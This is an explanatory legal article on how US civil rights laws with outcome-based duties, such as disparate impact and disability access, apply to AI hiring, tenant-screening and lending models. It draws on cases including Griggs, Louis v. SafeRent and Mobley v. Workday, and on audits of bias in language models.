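# Can existing civil rights law govern AI? Technology-neutral outcome duties applied to algorithms

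## What is an outcome-based duty, and which civil rights laws impose one?

Civil rights law in the United States consists mainly of statutes that forbid discrimination in employment, housing, credit, health care and publicly funded services. The statutes cover discrimination based on race, sex, age, disability, national origin and similar grounds, which lawyers call protected traits. Congress passed most of them between 1964 and 1990, without artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. Employers, landlords, lenders, hospitals and public offices now use AI systems to rank applicants, screen tenants, price loans and translate conversations, and courts and agencies have had to decide whether the statutes cover these systems.

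Many legal rules prescribe a design. Federal accessibility standards, for example, limit the slope of a new wheelchair ramp to one inch of rise for every twelve inches of length, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. Other rules require a result and leave the means open. A city that holds court hearings must let a person who uses a wheelchair attend them. It may install a lift, build a ramp or move the hearing to a ground-floor room, but if the person cannot get in, the city has not complied, even if it built a ramp carefully.

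The duty to get the person into the hearing is an outcome-based duty, meaning that courts judge the city by what happens to people, regardless of its method or intention. It is also technology-neutral because its wording refers to no technology, so it applies to a paper test and an AI model alike. If the city moves its hearings onto video, the ramp standard no longer applies, but the city must still let the person take part. Compliance with an outcome-based duty can be harder to predict. A builder can know in advance that a ramp complies, but an employer that adopts a hiring model may not know whether its results are lawful until someone measures them and a judge rules.

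US civil rights law imposes two kinds of outcome-based duty: to avoid unjustified unequal effects on a group, and to give each person real access to a service.

### Griggs and the idea of disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A manager who refuses to hire women commits it, and so does one who sets software to reject them. To win a disparate treatment claim, the person suing has to prove intent. Disparate impact is an unjustified unequal effect of a neutral practice on a protected group. Where a statute forbids it, the person suing can win without proving intent.

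The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly confined Black workers to its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. When it ended that policy, it required a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (the part that covers employment) took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests for any job outside Labor. Neither test measured the ability to learn a particular job. The passing scores were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

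The rules applied to everyone, but their effects differed by race. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included the same two.

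The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, and the Supreme Court did not disturb that finding. Duke Power had even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Court still ruled against the company, and Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had directed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Duke Power could have kept its requirements despite their unequal effect if it had shown that they related to job performance, a defense known as business necessity. But a vice president testified that the company had adopted them on its own judgment that they would improve the workforce, and it had made no meaningful study of whether they predicted performance. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do the jobs well and win promotion without diplomas. The Court also stressed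 that the Act guarantees nobody a job and forbids preference for any group, minority or majority.

Duke Power argued that Title VII allowed its tests because they were professionally prepared, and the statute lets employers use a "professionally developed ability test". The Court accepted the EEOC's narrower reading, under which the test must also be job-related. Under the agency's guidelines, an outside organization's claim to expertise in test preparation did not by itself justify using its test. The same reasoning largely applies to an employer that buys a scoring model from a specialist vendor today.

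Critics still dispute the Court's reading of Title VII in *Griggs*. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises federal agencies, treats that reading as controversial because the statute bars discrimination "because of" race, which points to motive. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*, the notes to a report by a coalition of advocacy groups, relies on a different part of the same provision. That part describes results, barring employers from classifying people in any way that would "tend to deprive" them of opportunities or "otherwise adversely affect" their status because of race. Congress largely settled the statutory question for Title VII in 1991 by writing disparate impact into the Act, but people still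 dispute whether the Constitution permits such liability.

An outcome-based duty matters more for AI than it did for diploma requirements. In *When Machines Discriminate*, Bains argues that few AI systems are built to discriminate on purpose, and that their data and design are often trade secrets or too complex to inspect. Bains writes as an advocate, but is right about the practical problem. A plaintiff who has to prove intent may find no evidence of it in a statistical model, even when the model rejects one group far more often than another.

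### The three steps and who carries the burden

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about jobs at Alaskan salmon canneries, the Supreme Court held that an employer need only produce some evidence of a business justification. The workers then had to persuade the judge that the justification failed. Congress reversed that allocation in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and set out a three-step test at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k). The key verb in the amended text, in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964), is "demonstrates", which Congress defined as meeting the burdens of both production (bringing evidence) and persuasion (convincing the court).

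1. The plaintiff must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If the plaintiff shows that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". An employer that proves the practice does not cause the disparity has no need to justify it.
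3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by demonstrating that another practice would meet the same need with a smaller unequal effect, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative.

When the evidence is thin, the burden of proof decides the case. If neither side can show whether a model's score predicts job performance, the employer loses at the second step under the 1991 Act, but would have won under *Wards Cove*. Opacity still hurts the plaintiff at the first step, because a rejected applicant rarely knows which part of a hiring process caused the disparity, or even that software was used. The clause on inseparable processes helps only if the applicant first shows that the parts cannot be separated.

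The Act does not define "job related" or "business necessity". The Office of Legal Counsel sets out the same three steps but interprets the second in employers' favor, requiring only that a practice rationally serve a valid business purpose. Its opinion guides executive agencies but does not bind judges. Business necessity is not a defense to intentional discrimination. Employers also may not correct unequal test results by adjusting scores or setting different pass marks by race or sex, which rules out the simplest way of equalizing a model's results.

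### Access duties

Unlike disparate impact, which compares groups, an access duty requires that each person get meaningful access to a service. The main access duties are in Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which binds recipients of federal money, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA). The "meaningful access" standard comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), which the disabled plaintiffs lost.

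Tennessee, facing a shortfall in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, proposed to cut the number of hospital days it covered each year from 20 to 14. Nobody disputed that in the previous year 27.4% of disabled Medicaid patients who used hospitals had needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of other patients. Under a pure disparate-impact theory, the state would have had to justify the cut.

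Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Court, saw merit in both sides' positions. Congress had understood discrimination against disabled people as mostly the product of "thoughtlessness and indifference", so a law limited to deliberate hostility would have missed its main targets, such as entrance steps, which architects don't build to keep wheelchairs out. But disabled people's circumstances often differ from other people's, so almost any policy affects them differently. If every difference counted, each federally funded body would have to study how everything it did affected disabled people. The Court therefore rejected the view that every unequal effect is enough to make a case under Section 504, and assumed, without deciding, that the section covers some unequal effects.

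The Court replaced the comparison between groups with a test of access. An otherwise qualified disabled person must have meaningful access to the benefit, and the provider may have to make reasonable accommodations to secure it. The provider may not define the benefit so narrowly that it excludes disabled people. Tennessee passed the test because its benefit was 14 days of hospital care, which disabled patients could use as fully as anyone else. The state had never promised "adequate health care" to suit each patient's needs. The Court also limited the duty, drawing on an earlier case about a nursing student with a serious hearing disability. A provider must make reasonable changes but need not alter the fundamental nature of its program.

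Group statistics were not enough to win in *Choate*, and an access case does not require them. The Supreme Court's *A. J. T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025) concerned a single teenager with epilepsy whose seizures kept her out of school before noon. Her Minnesota district refused her evening lessons, and for three years she received 4.25 hours of teaching a day while other pupils typically had 6.5. Her claim did not depend on how other disabled pupils fared. The Court held unanimously that pupils need not prove bad faith or gross misjudgment by school officials, a requirement that some lower courts had imposed only in education cases.

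The Court noted that in other disability cases, appeals courts let plaintiffs establish a violation and obtain an injunction (an order to act or to stop) without proving intent. Plaintiffs generally must prove more to win money damages, and most appeals courts accept "deliberate indifference", meaning the defendant disregarded a strong likelihood of violating someone's rights. The district also argued that every disability case, in or out of school, should require proof of bad faith. The Court declined to consider that argument because the district had raised it too late, so the question remains open.

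Disability regulations contain a more specific access duty, effective communication, which requires communication with disabled people to be as effective as communication with others. This duty often comes up with captioning software and automated interviews.

### Which statutes reach effects

Congress wrote disparate impact expressly into Title VII, but for several other statutes judges have had to infer from the wording whether effects alone can be unlawful. The clearest example is the Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), which settled the question for the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

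A Texas nonprofit that helps low-income families find homes sued the state agency that distributes federal tax credits for affordable housing, arguing that the agency granted too many credits for housing in mostly Black inner-city areas of Dallas and too few in white suburbs. The trial judge found that the agency had approved credits for 49.7% of proposed non-elderly units in areas that were less than 10% white, compared with 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white.

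The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows claims based on effects. The Act bars sellers and landlords from turning people away because of race, and adds that they may not "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home on that ground. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion read that last phrase as referring to consequences, equivalent to "otherwise adversely affect" in Title VII. Texas objected that people act "because of race" only if race is a reason for their action. The majority answered that Title VII and the age discrimination statute use the same "because of" wording, and that the Court had already allowed effects claims under both. It also pointed out that when Congress amended the Act in 1988, all nine federal appeals courts to consider the question had accepted effects claims, and Congress kept the wording. Congress also added exemptions that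 would have been pointless if the Act did not allow effects claims, such as one for excluding people with convictions for drug dealing.

The majority limited the right it had recognized. A statistical gap alone is not enough; the plaintiff must identify a policy that causes it, a requirement the Court called "robust causality". Defendants must have room to explain the valid interests behind their policies, and judges should prefer race-neutral remedies. The Court sent the Texas case back, suggesting that the plaintiff might only be second-guessing a choice between two reasonable approaches. Morris-Sammons (2025) argues in *Pleading for Housing Justice* that the causation requirement has since become a serious obstacle, because plaintiffs must show a direct link from policy to effect and courts leave the history of segregation out of the analysis. The requirement can be hard to meet for a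 tenant-screening model, whose unequal results may come from the data, the weights, the landlord's cutoff or all three.

The table gives the position for the eight statutes that matter most for AI.

| Statute | Key words | Who is bound | Can effects alone be unlawful? | Can private people sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment, 1964) | "otherwise adversely affect" | Employers with 15 or more employees and their agents; employment agencies; unions | Yes, by statute since 1991 | Yes, after a charge to the EEOC |
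| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA, 1967) | "otherwise adversely affect" | Employers with 20 or more employees | Yes for employees, unless a reasonable factor other than age explains the effect; contested for applicants | Yes, after a charge to the EEOC |
| ADA (1990) | "excluded from participation in or be denied the benefits of" (public bodies) | Employers, public bodies, businesses open to the public | Often; failure to accommodate needs no proof of intent | Yes; remedies vary by type of defendant |
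| Section 504 (1973) | "solely by reason of her or his disability" | Recipients of federal money | In part; *Choate* assumed that some effects count | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | "otherwise make unavailable or deny" | Sellers, landlords, lenders and others who control access to housing | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA, 1974) | "discriminate against any applicant" | Creditors | Disputed; no Supreme Court ruling | Yes |
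| Title VI (federally funded programs, 1964) | "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" | Recipients of federal money | Not under the statute; only under agency rules, several of them now repealed | Only over intentional discrimination |
| Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2010) | "on the ground prohibited under" Title VI, Section 504 and two other statutes | Federally funded health programs | Disputed; depends on the statute it borrows from | Yes over intent; courts disagree over effects |

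The ADEA copies Title VII's phrase about adverse effects, and in 2005 the Supreme Court allowed employees to bring effects claims for age. But Congress extended the Title VII clause to "applicants for employment" in 1972, while the matching ADEA clause still covers only an employer's "employees". Two federal appeals courts have concluded that rejected applicants cannot bring effects claims for age under the ADEA. Under those rulings, an applicant screened out by a résumé filter could not bring such a claim.

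The ECOA is the most openly contested of these laws. de Kervor and Levine (2026), two lawyers who oppose the current administration's policy, report that the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the credit statute covers only intentional discrimination, because it lacks any phrase like "otherwise make unavailable". This argument follows the method of *Inclusive Communities*, but in that decision the Supreme Court also found effects liability under the Fair Housing Act's lending provision, where the operative word is "discriminate" and no catch-all phrase follows. The Court cited a 1979 case that had read the same word to cover effects. de Kervor and Levine also note that a federal appeals court upheld an effects verdict under both the housing and credit statutes in 2025, and that the Supreme Court declined to review it. Lenders therefore cannot safely assume that the credit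 statute covers only intentional discrimination.

Whether Section 504 covers disparate impact is similarly unsettled, because the Court only assumed in *Choate* that it covers some. In *CVS Pharmacy v. Doe*, a later case over prescription benefits, the Justice Department argued that it does. The ACLU's *CVS Pharmacy Inc v John Doe One Amici Brief* added that Congress had endorsed this reading when it built the Section 504 regulations into the ADA. The parties ended the case in 2021 before the Court decided.

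### Who may sue

The last column of the table often matters more than the one before it. A private right of action lets an affected person, and not only an agency, sue under a law. Without one, a ban on discriminatory effects depends entirely on officials' willingness to enforce it.

This happened to Title VI in the Supreme Court's *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Alabama had made English its official language and then decided to give its driver's license exam only in English. Martha Sandoval sued on behalf of people who could not take the test in English. The state's public safety department received money from the federal Justice and Transportation Departments, whose regulations barred recipients from using methods that had the effect of discriminating by national origin. Sandoval won in the trial court and on appeal.

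The Supreme Court reversed, five to four, without considering whether the English-only policy was discriminatory. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that Section 601 of Title VI bans only intentional discrimination and that private people may sue to enforce it. Section 602 lets agencies issue regulations, and the Court assumed that these could validly forbid unequal effects. But such regulations forbid conduct that Section 601 permits, so the right to sue under Section 601 does not extend to them. Only Congress can create a private right to enforce federal law, and the majority found no sign that it had done so in Section 602. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), a case about Chinese-speaking schoolchildren who received no help with English, the Court had read Section 601 itself to cover effects, but it had since abandoned that reading.

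Language access therefore has much weaker legal protection than disability access, although the practical problem can be identical. Suppose a state licensing office replaces its examiners with an AI system that understands English well and Spanish badly. The office takes federal money, so Title VI applies to it. A Spanish-speaking applicant who fails because of the system's errors can sue only by proving that the state meant to disadvantage people by national origin. The Justice Department could once have acted on the effect alone under its own regulation, but it repealed the effects provisions in December 2025, and the Transportation Department has followed. A deaf applicant who fails because of the same system can sue under Section 504 and the ADA without proving intent, and seek a court order for an accessible test.

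In most cases, the civil rights statutes Congress wrote with diplomas, rented rooms and hospital care in mind apply to AI models without amendment. But they can govern a model only if someone notices its effect, can prove it, and has the right to sue over it.

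## How is a discriminatory effect proved when a model makes the decision?

At the first step of a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff must name a particular practice, show that a protected group fares worse under it, and show that the practice causes the difference. The workers in *Griggs* knew which requirements held them back and had official figures to cite. When a model makes the decision, the evidence usually exists because software can record a score and an outcome for every applicant. However, the employer or the vendor holds that evidence. Even after the plaintiff obtains it, the two sides can disagree about how to measure the difference.

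### Two ways to measure a gap

Suppose a hiring model advances 400 of 1,000 white applicants and 140 of 500 Black applicants, so the selection rates are 40% and 28%.

The simplest measure divides the lower rate by the higher one. Here the ratio is 0.70, below the 0.80 threshold known as the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from employee selection guidelines that the EEOC and other federal agencies issued in 1978. The EEOC is close to withdrawing those guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Agencies used the rule to decide which gaps deserved attention, but it never bound the courts. The guidelines also allowed exceptions. A smaller gap could still count if it was statistically significant, and a larger one might not if it rested on very few people.

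The other common measure is a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. Together the two groups had 540 successes among 1,500 applicants, or 36%. If race made no difference, the gap between groups of these sizes would still vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)), or about 2.6 percentage points. The actual gap of 12 points is about 4.6 standard errors, a multiple known as z. Chance alone would produce a z beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time, and one beyond 4.6 only a few times in a million. Courts typically use the 5% level as the threshold for significance, according to Bains.

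The two measures can point in opposite directions, as the second and third rows of this table show.

| Applicants advanced | Selection rates | Ratio | z | Extra Black applicants who would have advanced at the white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 white, 140 of 500 Black | 40% and 28% | 0.70 | 4.6 | 60 |
| 20 of 50 white, 7 of 25 Black | 40% and 28% | 0.70 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 400,000 of 1 million white, 390,000 of 1 million Black | 40% and 39% | 0.975 | 14.5 | 10,000 |

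The second row could represent a small employer using the same model. Its ratio is as low as the large employer's, but chance alone would produce a gap of that size about three times in ten. If the model had advanced one more Black applicant, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The ratio also depends on whether it is calculated from acceptances or rejections. A model that advances 95% of white applicants and 85% of Black applicants has an acceptance ratio of 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule, but it rejects Black applicants at three times the rate of white applicants.

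A significance test has a different weakness. Its z-score grows with the number of applicants, so almost any gap becomes significant with enough data. The one-point gap in the third row has a far higher z-score than the twelve-point gap in the first.

The third row describes a large hiring platform, where a one-point gap means 10,000 people lose a chance at a job. If those applicants were spread evenly over 1,000 employers, each employer's data would give a z of about 0.5, too small to distinguish the gap from random variation. Larger gaps can also become undetectable when the data are split. Combining twenty employers like the one in the second row gives exactly the figures in the first row, so a plaintiff with one employer's records might fail to prove an effect that the vendor's combined records would show clearly.

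Courts disagree about gaps that are statistically significant but small. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a hair test for drugs that nearly all officers of both races passed, so the ratio of pass rates was close to 1. The federal appeals court in Boston still found a disparate impact because the difference was statistically significant. Some other courts also ask whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice. A platform with a statistically significant one-point gap could lose at the first step under the Boston court's approach and win at that step elsewhere.

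### What counts as the practice

When an employer uses a paper test, the test is the practice being challenged, but when it uses a model, the plaintiff could challenge the whole model, one of its inputs, the cutoff score, or the model together with the recruiter who reads its output. The choice affects the statistics used to show a discriminatory effect.

Changing the cutoff alone can greatly change the ratio of Black to white pass rates. Suppose both groups' scores in the example follow bell curves of equal width, and the Black average is a third of a standard deviation lower. A cutoff that passes 40% of white applicants then passes 28% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. If the employer lowers the cutoff until 90% of white applicants pass, about 83% of Black applicants pass, and the ratio rises to 0.92. If it raises the cutoff until 5% of white applicants pass, about 2.4% of Black applicants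 pass, and the ratio falls to 0.48. A vendor that tests the model at one cutoff therefore learns little about its effect at another.

Challenging a single input, such as a gap in employment, makes causation easier to show in principle. An expert can rerun the model on the same applicants without that input and see how the results change, which nobody could do with a human manager's judgment. But the expert needs access to the model, and the test may mislead if other inputs carry the same information. For example, a model without a field for employment gaps may still infer them from the dates on a résumé. The plaintiff may then have to rely on Title VII's clause on inseparable processes.

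Often a person makes the final decision. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) note in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that an analyst can treat the model and its human user as one system and measure the final outcome. This works well when recruiters follow the model's ranking, but when they correct for it, the final outcomes may not show how the model affected the people it screened out.

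In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state required employees who wanted to become supervisors to pass a written test. The pass rate was 80% for white candidates and 54% for Black candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates, and argued that this made the overall result fair. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Title VII protects each individual, including the Black candidates who had failed the test and never reached the next stage. An employer whose model screens out applicants early therefore cannot defend it simply by pointing to balanced hiring at the end.

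### Whom to compare

The plaintiff also has to choose the right group for comparison. Bains explains that courts compare the people an employer selected with those who were qualified and available, not with the general population. In *Wards Cove*, the cannery workers compared the mostly nonwhite cannery jobs with the mostly white skilled jobs. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because most cannery workers were not candidates for the skilled jobs. The 1991 Act did not change this part of the decision.

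The choice of comparison group can settle a case. *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) was a suit over intentional discrimination, but it relied on the same kind of statistics. Fewer than 2% of the Missouri district's teachers were Black, compared with 15.4% of teachers in the surrounding labor market if that market included the city of St. Louis, and 5.7% if it did not. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide which figure was right.

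In online hiring, the obvious pool is everyone who applied, though the employer can reasonably ask to leave out the many applicants who lack something the job requires, such as a nursing license. But if the employer uses the model's own score to define who is qualified, everyone the model rejected is unqualified by definition, and the gap disappears from the figures.

### When nobody recorded race

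A model can produce unequal results without any data on race, but measuring those results requires knowing or estimating applicants' race. Many applicants decline to state it, and federal rules generally bar lenders from asking except for mortgages. Analysts therefore often estimate race from surname and neighborhood, which introduces errors. Suppose that in the first example the analyst labels 100 of the Black applicants as white and 100 of the white applicants as Black, at random. The measured rates become 38.8% and 30.4%, and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.78. The gap is still significant, but it has shrunk by almost a third. In practice the errors are rarely random, and they can also exaggerate a gap, because neighborhood reflects income, which may affect the outcome itself.

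The federal government may soon collect less of this data. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed to end the reports in which larger employers, unions, schools and state and local governments count their workers by race and sex. Those reports cover people who already have jobs, so they can't show selection rates, but they can help identify employers worth investigating.

Employers also have a reason not to measure disparities, or at least not to do it openly. *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026), a National Law Review article written for employers, warns that an employer that analyzes its own workforce without involving lawyers may have to hand the results to an opponent. It advises employers to have lawyers direct the analysis so that it stays confidential. It also points out that a large unexplained gap can serve as circumstantial evidence of intent, so an employer that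 worries only about disparate-impact claims may underestimate its risk. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over hiring software, the court has already had to rule on access to bias tests.

### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that paid about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan Management Group, which managed the apartment, turned her down because of her SafeRent Score, a number from 200 to 800 that SafeRent Solutions sells to landlords as a prediction of how a tenant will perform on a lease. Louis offered references from a landlord and an employer, but Metropolitan answered that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening. By her account, she ended up paying $200 a month more for an apartment in an area with more crime.

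Louis sued both companies in 2022 with Monica Douglas, another Black voucher holder, and a local agency that helps people find housing. Judge Angel Kelley of the federal trial court in Massachusetts set out their allegations in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023). The plaintiffs alleged that the score drew on credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and eviction records, counted debts unrelated to renting, and ignored vouchers. Ignoring vouchers was a serious omission because public housing authorities pay on average over 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, according to *Rental Applicants Using Housing Vouchers Settle Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action Against SafeRent* (2024), a press release from the tenants' lawyers at Greater Boston Legal Services. The plaintiffs also alleged that each landlord set its own minimum score without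 knowing how SafeRent weighted the inputs.

The companies asked Kelley to dismiss the case before the two sides had exchanged evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim. In July 2023 Kelley let the housing discrimination claims proceed under both the Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law. She dismissed a separate consumer-protection claim because the complaint did not describe conduct bad enough to count as unfair.

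Kelley accepted that supplying and using the score was a specific practice. Proving the disparity was harder, because the tenants had no figures on who had applied to SafeRent's customers or whom the score had rejected. They relied instead on national credit data, which showed median scores in October 2021 of 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers. Metropolitan objected that these figures were not evidence about the people who had applied to its buildings, and SafeRent objected that credit history was only one part of its formula. Kelley held that the inference was strong enough for now. If a low credit score makes rejection more likely, and Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely to have one, a policy that relies on credit will predictably reject them more often.

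On causation, the companies argued that some other factor in the score might explain any gap. Kelley replied that nearly all the factors were financial and reinforced one another, and that even an eviction could result from unpaid rent. The tenants could not state the factors' weights because SafeRent kept the weights secret, and Kelley refused to penalize the tenants for this "informational disadvantage". It did not help the companies that they had not created the racial gap in credit, because they had chosen to rely on it.

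The ruling makes it easier to start a case against a secret model, but inferring a model's probable results from its inputs gives much weaker evidence than selection rates do. To win at trial, the tenants would probably have needed SafeRent's own records. Six days earlier, after a Connecticut trial over a different screening product, another judge had ruled for the same company, under its former name, CoreLogic. The plaintiffs in that case had not proved that the company itself denied anyone housing or made it unavailable.

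The Massachusetts case settled before reaching that point. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) required SafeRent to pay up to $2.275 million. Of this, $1.175 million was for rejected voucher holders and the cost of running the settlement, and up to $1.1 million was for their lawyers. The data that SafeRent agreed to hand over for contacting applicants included names, addresses and Social Security numbers, but not race. People who claimed as Black or Hispanic applicants had to declare their race under penalty of perjury.

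SafeRent also accepted limits on its scoring for five years. When a landlord uses its "affordable" model, the company must supply the underlying records without a score or a recommendation to accept or decline. Landlords who use its other models get a score only if they certify that the applicant has no voucher. SafeRent can score voucher holders again only after an outside body, by default the National Fair Housing Alliance, finds the score valid for them. But the agreement lets SafeRent pass on an ordinary credit score from another company, such as FICO, if it names the source. A landlord can therefore still reject voucher holders for poor credit, which was at the center of the complaint.

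The settlement sets no legal precedent, although the tenants' lawyers called it precedent-setting. Precedent comes from a court's decision on a point of law, and a judge who approves a class settlement decides only whether the deal is fair to the people it covers. Kelley's *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) dismissed the claims for good and barred anyone from using the settlement as evidence that SafeRent had done wrong. SafeRent said it still believed that its scores complied with the law, and that litigation was "time-consuming and expensive", Fortune (2024) reported. Other judges can cite the 2023 ruling if they find it persuasive, but it does not bind them because it came from a trial court, and it decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed.

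### What audits of résumé screening can prove

Researchers outside a company can test a model without the company's records by sending it matched pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. Economists have long tested human employers this way. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and decide, yes or no, whether to offer a phone screen, which gave 24,024 pairs per model.

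The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, advanced candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. In the 1,396 pairs where it advanced only one candidate, it chose the white-named candidate 953 times and the Black-named candidate 443 times. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favored women. Title VII protects white and male applicants too, so a gap in either direction could be unlawful.

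These gaps are highly significant, but nearly all of them are far too small to violate the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about nine in ten candidates, so the ratio of selection rates was about 0.98. Only Claude 3 Haiku was near the threshold, advancing roughly 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of about 0.8.

The result also depends on what the researchers ask for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They changed the name, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive words, but kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five models then estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. All five gave the male versions higher average salaries in both roles, by 1% to 3%.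 As a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries that averaged $899 higher for men, although it had advanced women more often than men in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

Part of the salary gap came from wording. Keita and colleagues described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. In a smaller test that gave both versions the same descriptions, the name, title and pronouns explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap in cases where they had a detectable effect. The comparisons by race are less reliable, because the four models checked for whether they recognized the intended group identified the white versions only 8% of the time.

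A paired audit is strong evidence of causation, because if only the name changes and the answer changes with it, the name made the difference. But this is closer to proof of disparate treatment than of disparate impact. Neutral criteria usually harm a group through real differences in schooling, credit or work history, and a paired audit holds those constant. Duke Power's diploma rule would have passed one, since it treated white and Black applicants with the same schooling in the same way. Passing a paired audit therefore does not clear an employer of disparate impact.

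An unfavorable audit has limits in court too. Gao and colleagues used one prompt, fictitious candidates and general-purpose models, the newest of them from April 2026. An employer's system may use another model, different instructions and its own cutoff, and a defendant will point out that none of the candidates applied for its jobs. Such an audit could still help make a plaintiff's claim plausible at the start of a case, as the national credit figures did for Louis, and give a judge a reason to order disclosure. With access to the employer's system, the plaintiff's expert could repeat the paired test on it and calculate selection rates for real applicants.

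## Who is liable when a vendor's model screens people out?

Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA bind employers and employment agencies. A company that writes screening software and licenses it to thousands of employers is not obviously either one. If only employers are liable, a rejected applicant has to sue them one at a time, and each can answer that it did not build the model and does not know how it works. The leading case on whether the vendor is also liable is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, filed in the federal trial court in San Francisco in February 2023. It has not reached trial, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminates. But the judges have already ruled on who counts as an employer, which applicants can sue and what evidence they can get.

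### One applicant and more than 100 rejections

Workday sells human resources software to more than 11,500 organizations, by its own count. Its recruiting product collects job applications through a page on the employer's website, and employers can switch on features that assess the applicants. One of these, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low.

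Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, customer service and IT support. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out his allegations in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing contract work that he said required the same qualifications. Another was at the insurer Unum, where he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

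Mobley's résumé showed his college and his graduation year, 1995, from which a model could infer his race and age. Some employers also required a Workday-branded personality test, and he alleged that people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on it. The plaintiffs also say that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which would teach it those employers' biases. Workday disputes this, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), a news report from Dayton's BIN 1340.

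Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show why the statutes covered Workday, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley filed a more detailed complaint the next month. The EEOC, which has since changed its position on such cases, supported him against Workday's second attempt to have the suit dismissed.

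### Why a vendor can be an employer's agent

In July 2024 Lin let Mobley's disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had held that an outside company can be liable as an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association* (1982), for example, the court held an outside administrator liable under Title VII for calculating retirement benefits from mortality tables that gave men higher payments.

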